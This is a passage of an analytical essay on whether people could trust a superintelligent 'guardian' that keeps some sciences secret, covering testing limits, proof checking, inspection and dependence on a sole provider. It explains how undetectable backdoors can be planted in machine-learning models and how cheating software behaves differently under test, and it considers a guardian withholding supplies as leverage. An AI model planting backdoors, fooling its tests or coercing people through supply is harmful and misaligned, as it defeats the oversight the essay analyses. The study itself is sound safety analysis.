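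This works only if someone can tell that the product caused the death. The vaccine's clots stood out because they came with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. If a product instead caused one extra heart attack per million users, the increase would be nearly impossible to notice. Suppose one person in 500 has a heart attack in a given year. About 6,000 of 3 million people who took a placebo would have one, compared with about 6,003 of 3 million who took the product. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 110. To reliably detect an increase this small, a trial would need some 30 billion people in each group.

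Even a larger trial misses effects that appear after it ends. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. About one in 1,000 of the daughters later developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, often in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed 3 million mothers for a year would have missed these cancers. Doctors in Boston linked the cancer to the drug only because it was almost unheard of in women that young.

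The guardian could wait twenty years between stages of a release. That would be reasonable for a sweetener, which nobody urgently needs, but patients with a fatal brain disease would die before a treatment reached them.

The rule of three also treats each user as a separate test, which is wrong for dangers that reach everyone at once. If a severe solar storm would disable a certain heart implant, 3 million people using it during a calm year would provide no evidence of the fault, and the first severe storm would then disable all their implants on the same day.

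### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers have the same problem with software that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies would only reduce the wait to 114 years.

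Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining bugs are the ones that rarely cause failures. In one experiment Butler and Finelli analyzed, repairs had reduced a program's failures from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

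A guardian could test far more copies of a product than an aircraft company could. If a million copies ran without failure for about three and a half years, the rule of three would put the risk below the target. But a test with a million copies is already a large release, and it is informative only if the copies run under the same conditions as they will in later use.

Programs that people use only occasionally are easier to test. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, testers would need about 16 months to check a program that runs once a day, if each trial run took a tenth of a second. A program that designs drugs could take much longer to test, even if people rarely used it, because someone would also have to judge whether each answer was right, which can take years for a drug.

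### When the maker may be cheating

So far this section has assumed that a product behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

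Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. People who test a guardian's products should likewise choose the time, place and method themselves, and keep their choice secret until the test begins. The choice would be hard to hide from a superintelligence with worldwide surveillance.

Unannounced tests also have a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program with a hidden back door. Anyone who knows the company's secret key can change a few insignificant digits in any application and get the loan approved.

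One of their constructions uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program treats part of every application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it works normally. The bank could send test applications for years without hitting a valid signature by chance. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it.

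The bank might still find this back door by reading the program, because the code includes the part that checks signatures. A second kind of back door, which reading the program would not reveal, applies to a simple kind of neural network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company picks numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. No efficient test can tell this network from a clean one, even given all its numbers and training data. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the network's answer to any input by adding the pattern to that input.

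This second theorem needs a stronger assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. "Efficient" here means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem does not cover the much deeper networks in today's leading AI systems, which adjust all their layers during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

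They also discuss how the bank could defend itself. It could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company had used them, but it would have to know the training method, which a guardian would withhold. It could instead add random noise to several copies of each application and average the answers. This disrupts a back door if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it, but the company may have anticipated this and chosen a larger change. In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some mathematically simple tasks, users can remove back doors without being able to detect them.

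Medicines pose a similar difficulty, though no comparable theorem exists for them. A drug could be harmful only in combination with one particular substance, and testers could not try every substance.

### Proofs that travel with a program

Instead of testing a program, a user can ask its maker to prove something about it. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger:

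1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may write only to certain parts of the memory.
2. The maker sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer works out from the program exactly what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line and rejects it if any step is invalid.

The maker has to find a proof that the program obeys the policy, which may be hard, but the user can check that proof easily. The user doesn't need to trust the maker or understand the program. If somebody alters the program before it reaches the user, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy.

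A guardian could use this method for software, but the user's computer has to read the program, so the user could read it too. The larger gap is in the policy, because a program that controls an insulin pump could follow every rule about memory and still give a fatal dose. To rule that out, someone would have to specify a safe dose for every patient in every condition, and the proof would be only as good as that specification.

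### Comparing warheads without looking inside

If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors have to check that the objects going into the dismantling plant are real warheads, but they must not learn how the warheads are designed. The usual proposal is to put an automatic measuring device behind an "information barrier" that shows only a green or red light. The host country then worries that the device will leak the design, and the inspectors worry that the host has tampered with the device.

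Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed another method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. An earlier paper by the three, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She secretly puts equal, random numbers of marbles into two buckets, then empties one bag into each. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags, but he can't tell how many marbles came from a bag. (Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets, and Bob first inspects nine of them to check that she filled them equally.)

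For warheads, the marbles are bubbles that neutrons leave in a detector made of gel. The physical version works like this:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have reason to think is real, for example one from a deployed missile.
2. In private, the host prepares two identical sets of detectors. Each already contains the "negative" of the warhead's neutron image, with more bubbles where the warhead blocks more neutrons.
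3. The inspectors decide at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the item they are testing.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds its image to the negative.
5. The inspectors count the bubbles.

If *N* is the number of bubbles the beam would produce with nothing in the way, and *R* is the number it produces at a given spot behind the reference warhead, the host loads that spot with *N* − *R*. A test item that lets through enough neutrons for *T* bubbles gives a total of

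(*N* − *R*) + *T*

If the item is identical, *T* equals *R*, so the total is *N* everywhere, apart from random variation. The inspectors see a blank image, which they could have predicted without a warhead.

A host with a fake could prepare a negative that matched the fake, but the inspectors might use it on the real warhead. With two objects, the host has an even chance of being caught each time, assuming the detectors always show a mismatch. After five rounds the chance of escaping is 1 in 32. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, also allow for imperfect detectors. With *n* objects and a probability *β* of missing a mismatch, a host escapes one round with a probability of at most

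1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*β*

For ten objects and a *β* of 0.1, that is 19 per cent.

They tried the method on aluminum and steel cubes hidden under a hood. An identical arrangement gave a blank image. Three altered arrangements were easy to detect, but replacing one steel cube with aluminum gave a less certain result. They thought this case called for more tests or a stricter threshold.

Matching the reference object shows that an item is a warhead only if the reference is itself a warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, that every item could match and all of them could be equivalent to an empty container. They also warn that a failed test reveals part of the negative, and that even a slight misalignment could leak information over many tests.

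A guardian's customers could find a reference more easily. They could keep some sealed devices that had gone through a long trial and compare new ones with them. The evidence from the trial would then extend to later batches, and a guardian could not quietly substitute something else. Each kind of product might need a different measurement, since a neutron image would not distinguish two similar drugs. But if the trial had missed a delayed harm, all the matching devices would share it.

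### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it was 17 million lines long. Someone who read a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to finish it.

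Nobody had to read the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to check it, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted it.

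Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Even so, people were sure the theorem was true well before they could understand why. By November 22, Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages but still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

This is the best example so far of people relying on an AI's result without understanding it. The proof wasn't secret, since anyone can download it. In principle a guardian could hide such a proof, because any mathematical proof can be turned into a zero-knowledge proof, as Glaser and colleagues note, but that might be impractically slow for a proof this long.

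The computer checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if *n* is at least 3, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to see in two lines, but the formal statement of a theorem that classifies the building blocks of finite symmetry groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

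A correct proof also doesn't guarantee that the explanation beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written argument that came with it. The theorem is proved either way, but a reader who learned the subject from the written argument might learn something false that the computer check would not catch.

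Experts had vetted a short formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared. Nobody has a formal statement of "this injection is safe". Writing one would require a mathematical model of the human body, and a proof would then show only that the injection is safe in the model. In a restricted field, the most important parts of that model might be secret.

### Inspectors and independent AI checkers

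The guardian could also let a few cleared inspectors read the secret design of a cure, ask questions and tell everyone else whether they were satisfied. They would not need a formal definition of safety, because they could use judgment and notice dangers that nobody had thought to specify.

The guardian could use only a few inspectors, because even a small panel might leak the secret over a century. The guardian could show each inspector only one part of a design, but faults often lie in how the parts work together. The inspectors would also have to learn the field from the guardian, so they might never hear about an objection it had overlooked.

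An AI checker could read much faster than a human inspector, and people could erase it after each inspection. If it reported only "pass" or "fail", a thousand verdicts would reveal at most 1,000 bits, about as much as one long sentence. The guardian would need to be sure that the checker had no other way to send information, and people would need to be sure that the guardian had not replaced the checker. Arms inspectors have the same two worries about information barriers.

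Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three AI checkers misses one dangerous flaw in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one in a billion. If a tenth of each checker's misses were flaws that all three missed, they would together miss about one in 10,000. AI systems that learn from much the same data could easily miss the same flaws.

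Proof checkers can have bugs that let invalid proofs through, as happened with Lean in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's official checker accepted the invalid proof because of a bug. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, also accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the proof exploited both.

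The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence against relying on a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that the main one had accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, is more favorable because a false proof now has to get past two programs. He adds that an OpenAI system later found more mistakes in the official checker, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, though friendly researchers were deliberately looking for those errors.

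Lean has since gained stronger checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura says a bug in the software that runs con-leche could still make it go wrong, so his colleagues also wrote a version in another language. People checked the Riemann proof with these and with checkers that others had written, which mattered because Claude had also helped to find that proof.

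A checker for a guardian's medicines would need to know a lot of biology as well as logic. If it could recognize a subtle flaw in an engineered virus, it could probably help design such a virus, so the guardian would have good reason to withhold it from everyone. Separate teams could build such checkers most easily before the guardian closed the field, while they could still learn the biology from different people and test their systems against one another. After that, only the guardian could teach a checker about new discoveries.

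## What is lost when people have a technology but do not understand it?

Suppose people have tested the guardian's cure in every way they can and are right to believe that it is safe, but they don't know why it works. Doctors have often been in that position with ordinary drugs, and their patients recovered anyway, so it is not obvious what people lose without an explanation.

### Answers first, explanations later

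Zittrain introduced the term "intellectual debt" in 2019, mainly with machine learning in mind. He took the idea from software, where programmers who patch a system in a hurry take on "technical debt" because somebody will eventually have to sort out the tangle. A society takes on intellectual debt when it puts off finding an explanation for a technology it uses, and it may never find one. The Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* quotes his remark that machine learning at its best gives answers "as succinct and impenetrable as those of a Magic 8-Ball", a fortune-telling toy, except that they seem to be consistently right.

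Aspirin is one of Zittrain's examples. A chemist at Bayer made it in 1897, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. (Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, when researchers worked out in atomic detail how aspirin blocks its target enzyme.) Doctors found a new use for it before anyone could explain how it worked. In the 1940s Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out bled more than usual, and he began giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks.

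The explanation was still useful. It showed that a small daily dose is enough to reduce clotting because aspirin permanently disables the enzyme in platelets, and platelets can't make more. It also helped chemists design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. One of these, Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which the chemists didn't understand enough to foresee, and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

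Zittrain does not think anyone should refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain it. He worries more about what happens when unexplained systems interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same used biology book. One always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other probably had no copy and planned to buy the rival's if an order came in, so it always charged 1.27059 times the rival's price. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by

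0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

After 41 rounds at that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $1.7 million, roughly the price of the cheaper copy when the biologist Michael Eisen heard about it. Each rule made sense by itself, and anyone who had seen both could have predicted the result. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting machine learning systems to be much less predictable.

### A debt that nobody may repay

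In Zittrain's examples, nobody yet knows how the technology works. The guardian would know but withhold the explanation, so some of his worries are less serious here. Students at MIT painted a model turtle so that Google's image recognition software misidentified it as a rifle. The software's makers could not have predicted this because they did not know how it recognized objects. A guardian would understand its own products far better and could warn people about any two that were harmful in combination.

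But people can normally clear an intellectual debt whenever they like by finding the missing explanation. Vane did not need Bayer's permission to study aspirin. Zittrain observes that financial debt shifts control from the borrower to the lender. That comparison fits a guardian better than it fits aspirin, whose explanation nobody was withholding. In a restricted field, the guardian withholds the explanation and forbids people to look for it themselves.

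Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet", a record of where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can see which ones most need explaining. A guardian could publish such a list for its own products. Hospitals would then know which treatments depended on closed science, though researchers could do nothing to explain them.

### Lemons and limes

The British navy partly lost a cure for scurvy because it did not understand why the cure worked. From 1795 it gave sailors lemon juice, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to limes, which grew in British colonies but protect much less well. The switch seemed safe because many people thought the acid in the fruit prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as sour as lemons. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

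An Arctic expedition came home in 1876 with severe scurvy even though it had carried lime juice. Some doctors later concluded that fruit juice had never been important and that the disease came from tainted meat. During the First World War, researchers in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. In the early 1930s, chemists identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents scurvy.

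People who don't know what matters in a product can't tell which of their changes are worth asking about. The navy had no reason to ask about switching from lemons to limes, because it thought it was keeping the part that mattered. A guardian would know the difference between the two fruits and could answer questions about any change that its leaflet did not cover, but people would have to realize that they should ask.

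Understanding has several practical uses, and a guardian could replace some of them better than others:

| Use | Example | Could the guardian do it instead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | Finding out why a treatment has stopped working | Yes, once somebody reports the problem |
| Transfer | Using the same principle against another disease | Yes, for needs it knows about |
| Foresight | Seeing that limes will not do | Only if it learns of the plan in time |
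| Noticing error | Seeing that the guardian's own dose is wrong | No, if it has overlooked the mistake |

### What counts as understanding

A guardian that answered every practical question would make up for most of these losses, but people would still lack an understanding of its answers. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to understand how it reached its predictions.

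They describe what is missing using an account of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. A table of measured pressures would be more precise, but it would not help answer questions it did not cover.

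By this standard, neither a product nor a leaflet, however long, gives understanding. Krenn and colleagues give the example of a material that revolutionizes batteries. Finding it would not count as understanding if chemists could not use the principles behind it elsewhere.

The ability to apply a principle to new problems is useful, but it also makes the knowledge dangerous. A biologist who can see how one change to a virus would help it reach the brain may also see how another would help it spread through the air. A guardian could not easily teach the useful part of this skill without also teaching the dangerous part.

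The guardian could give coarse explanations, though. A surgeon who reads in a leaflet that a drug slows clotting will know to stop it before an operation, while a weapon maker learns very little from the same leaflet. Some philosophers argue that even false theories can provide genuine understanding, so a simplified picture might help doctors even if it was wrong in the details that would help an attacker. The guardian would have to tell people that the picture was simplified to avoid deceiving the doctors who relied on it.

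How much people lose through secrecy also depends on whether they could have understood the science. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that really understands something should always be able to explain it to a human expert, even if it is far beyond what experts now know. They propose a test in which the machine teaches a student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the machine has understood. A guardian could not take this test in a restricted field without revealing what it knew.

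If they are right, only secrecy would keep experts from understanding the guardian's science. But some of that science might be too complicated for any human mind, and people would lose less if the guardian kept that part secret. The philosopher David Weinberger has suggested that some patterns in nature may be predictable without following any simple law, and nobody knows how much of biology is like that.

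### Thinking that one understands

People who overestimate how much they understood also lose less than they think. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then asked them to explain step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists, too, usually overestimate their understanding, especially when they have a mathematical model that predicts well.

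AI may make this worse. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI could lead to a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* summarizes the three illusions they describe. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand something that AI has modeled for them. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe that AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers. Messeri and Crockett did not measure how often scientists make these mistakes.

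Restricting a field could easily produce the second illusion. People who grew up after the guardian had closed virus engineering might mistake the remaining fields for the whole of biology, and wouldn't know which questions biologists had stopped asking.

The first illusion may be less dangerous if the guardian openly says that it is withholding explanations. In 2016 the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb reported experiments in which people read about invented discoveries, such as a glowing rock. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists could explain the discovery, even though they had not seen the explanation. This happened only when the explanation seemed available to them, not when it was secret. A patient who knows that the guardian is withholding the mechanism may therefore judge their own ignorance more accurately than one who assumes that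 doctors could explain it. The coarse explanations that would help surgeons could bring the illusion back.

### Mathematics after the proofs arrived

In 2026, AI began to produce mathematics faster than people could digest it. Computers can check many of the proofs, but checking each step of a proof doesn't mean understanding it. This was true before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls spending many hours on a difficult proof in 1985, as a new graduate student, until he felt he had verified every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition, and he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

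Many mathematicians are now in the same position as Fortnow in 1985. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says that most of the papers OpenAI released that October were hard to read, even for experts. But he expects people to understand them eventually and write enlightening versions. Fortnow had already got a clearer account of one proof by asking Claude to write it. People can work toward understanding these results because OpenAI published the papers.

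The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of such papers. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, its area or the reasons for studying it. The committee worries about talks whose speakers cannot answer basic questions about their own papers. For the 2027 meeting, all authors must be human, and each may have at most five submissions. At least one author of each paper must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

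The STOC committee guessed that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. The public list shows 1,665. Universities face the same problem when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onward, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

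These rules are good evidence that experts value understanding even where a computer can confirm the result, since making and watching the videos takes a lot of time. They are weaker evidence about what everyone else would lose. The experts also have careers to protect, and the committee has a practical reason to limit submissions.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (July 2026) in response to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. In the essay, he imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He thinks AI could have a similar effect within a decade or two if people no longer see a reason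 to spend years becoming experts. To resist this, he would give most of the credit for an AI's solution to the person who digests it and explains it to others.

A restricted field would be worse off than mathematics in either case. Gowers's survivors could at least start from the books, while the guardian would keep its new results to itself, so nobody could earn credit for explaining them. But if Gowers's fear comes true in the open fields too, people may understand little of what AI discovers anywhere, and they would then lose less by closing one field.

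Some people value understanding as an achievement, apart from its uses. Gowers has had that satisfaction for forty years and would be sad to lose it. But he finds it hard to use as an argument, because acting on it would mean doing mathematics much more slowly so that a tiny fraction of the world's population could enjoy the struggle. His doubt is even more convincing for medicine, since nobody should have to die so that a biologist can enjoy finding the cure.

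Zeilberger (2026), in *Opinion 196*, is cheerful about the prospect and expects people to do mathematics for fun, as they play chess, with perhaps fifty professional "math grandmasters". Chess players still enjoy the game decades after computers overtook them, but they are free to study any position they like. The guardian would have to forbid people from studying a restricted field, even as a hobby.

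The achievement also belongs to people other than the researchers. People who will never study cosmology may be glad that somebody has worked out how old the universe is, but they might feel differently if only a machine had the answer.

### Crumbs from the table

Gowers suggests that future mathematicians might select from a "vast sea" of AI-generated results and write books about them. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined such a profession in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story that Nature published in 2000. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them when they were embryos, now do the research. They share it from brain to brain over a digital link that ordinary people can't use.

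Human scientists have become interpreters of metahuman work. Some decipher translations of metahuman papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old work in genetics. Others take apart metahuman appliances to learn the physics behind them. The most speculative group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance. It is trying to explain neutrinos from a collider beneath the Gobi Desert, using a metahuman detector that no human understands.

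Some people in the story call this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel tools. The editorial replies that humans are not competing with metahumans and may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let an adult gradually become a metahuman.

This kind of interpretation can produce real knowledge. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, by a theoretical physicist, says ordinary work in the field is similar. Physicists calculate formulas by a slow, reliable method, look for patterns in them, and try to find the principle behind each pattern. The slow method already contains everything they discover, but not in a form people can understand.

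Chiang's metahumans keep nothing secret, and the only barrier for the scientists who interpret their work is that humans can't follow it. A guardian would have to worry that such scientists might succeed with its own work. In a restricted field, deciphering its papers, taking apart its devices, or learning its methods by watching its laboratories would all be leakage. The guardian could safely permit only the attempts it expected to fail, which would offer scientists little.

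The guardian could compromise by letting people study what a product does but not what it is made of. This would not reliably protect the secret, since biologists found the genes behind rapamycin's effects by watching what the drug did to yeast. The guardian could allow more study of products from harmless fields, and of old results once good defenses had made them safe. But if it could explain those results in plain language, there would be little reason to make people decipher them.

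### Everyone already relies on experts

Most people would not notice these losses, because they don't understand virus engineering now. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that depending on experts is unavoidable and usually rational. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, though he has never examined the evidence. Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally accept a claim because they have good grounds for thinking that an expert has the evidence for it, even though they may be unable to follow the expert's reasons or understand what the claim means. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

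Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analyzed the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows the paper's result.

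Hardwig's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks it degrading or irrational to use a cure they don't understand. It even supports trusting a guardian, because Hardwig says a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence, and the guardian would have it. For the patient, asking a doctor who relies on the guardian may feel no different from asking one who relies on a laboratory.

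People could not check the guardian the way a layperson can check a human expert. Hardwig would check a cardiologist by asking other doctors, and he admits that by himself he could spot only the more obvious frauds. In a field restricted to the guardian, there would be no other experts to ask. Hardwig also says bias matters less among equals, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it. The guardian has no equals, so people would have to judge it by its record and by what they believed about its motives.

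Hardwig's physicists could also fill gaps in their knowledge by asking a colleague or training a student. Nobody understood the whole experiment, but someone could understand each part. Hardwig writes that he can choose where to be intellectually independent, but he can't be independent everywhere. He struggled with freshman calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He would therefore lose little if a guardian withheld physics from him alone, but more if it also withheld physics from everyone he might have asked.

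A simple model shows why it matters whether a few people understand something or nobody does. Suppose the guardian has made a mistake, and each of *k* independent human experts has a chance *q* of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q*, the chance that any one expert notices the mistake, is 1 per cent, at least one of 500 experts would notice it more than 99 per cent of the time. Adding millions more would hardly help, so nearly everyone can safely remain ignorant, as Hardwig says. With 50 experts the chance falls to about 39 per cent, and with none it is zero. But a superintelligence's mistakes may be much harder to see. If *q* were one in a million, even 10,000 experts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching the mistake, so closing the field would remove very little protection against the guardian's errors.

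## What happens if the only provider fails or withdraws?

Human experts might rarely catch a superintelligence's mistakes, but people would badly need those experts if the guardian AI stopped working. A hospital that ran out of a drug that only the guardian made could not order it from anyone else, and no chemist would have learned to make it.

A sole provider can let people down in four ways:

- The guardian stops. A war, a solar storm or a fault in its software shuts it down, and deliveries end.
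- It makes the same mistake in every copy of a product. Deliveries continue, but the product fails everywhere at once.
- Someone captures it. A government or a group of insiders takes control and decides who gets what.
- It uses supply as leverage, withholding products until people do what it wants.

Even an aligned guardian could shut down or make honest mistakes. Alignment should rule out ordinary blackmail, but perhaps not every use of supplies as leverage. If a country were hiding a weapons laboratory, an aligned guardian might think it gentler to suspend shipments of an alloy than to send in robots. Suspending medicine would be much harder to defend, since most of the patients would have nothing to do with the laboratory.

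### Small risks over two centuries

Suppose a guardian has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any one year. Over 200 years, the longest that Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to rule, the chance that it fails at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A second guardian that could supply everything would greatly reduce the risk if the two failed independently. The chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.001², or one in a million, which is about 0.02 per cent over 200 years. But the same solar storm or mistaken theory could disable both. If a shared cause had even a 0.01 per cent chance of occurring each year, the total risk would rise to about 2 per cent.

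| Arrangement | Chance of losing all supply within 200 years |
| --- | --- |
| One guardian | 18% |
| Two independent guardians, with a failed one replaced within the year | 0.02% |
| Two independent guardians, with a failed one never replaced | 3.3% |
| Two guardians that are replaceable but share a cause of failure | 2% |

The rates are invented, but the comparison shows that a second guardian helps much less if nobody can replace the first. Human engineers would have trouble rebuilding a superintelligence quickly, so the surviving guardian would probably have to do it, and the replacement might share its weaknesses.

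### What it would cost to lose GPS

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and anyone can use its signal for free. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated that losing it would cost the United States $1 billion a day. The cost could be up to 50 per cent higher if the outage lasted several weeks in April and May, because so many American farmers rely on GPS for planting. RTI International, the institute that did the study, adds in *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* that the daily loss far outweighs the cost of building backups.

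The estimate assumes that the Russian, European and Chinese satellite systems would fail too. Losing GPS alone would presumably cost less, since many receivers can use the other signals.

Shipping came to depend on GPS without gaining much from it. O'Connor and colleagues found that by 2017 GPS had brought maritime industries negligible benefits over the older methods they could have kept using. But an outage would now cause serious trouble in ports and endanger people in small boats, partly because the United States switched off Loran, an older radio system, in favor of GPS. A guardian's product could create a similar dependence if it were slightly more convenient than an ordinary product and drove the ordinary one out of use.

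European governments also worried that the American military could restrict the signal. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian version less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 meters. In 2002 European ministers agreed to develop their own system, Galileo, which began offering services in December 2016. When Galileo broke down for almost a week in July 2019, receivers that could use both systems relied on GPS.

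A second provider works, but Europe took more than fourteen years to build one, even though all the science was public. A government that disliked depending on a guardian could not do the same, because the guardian would forbid the research.

### One faulty update

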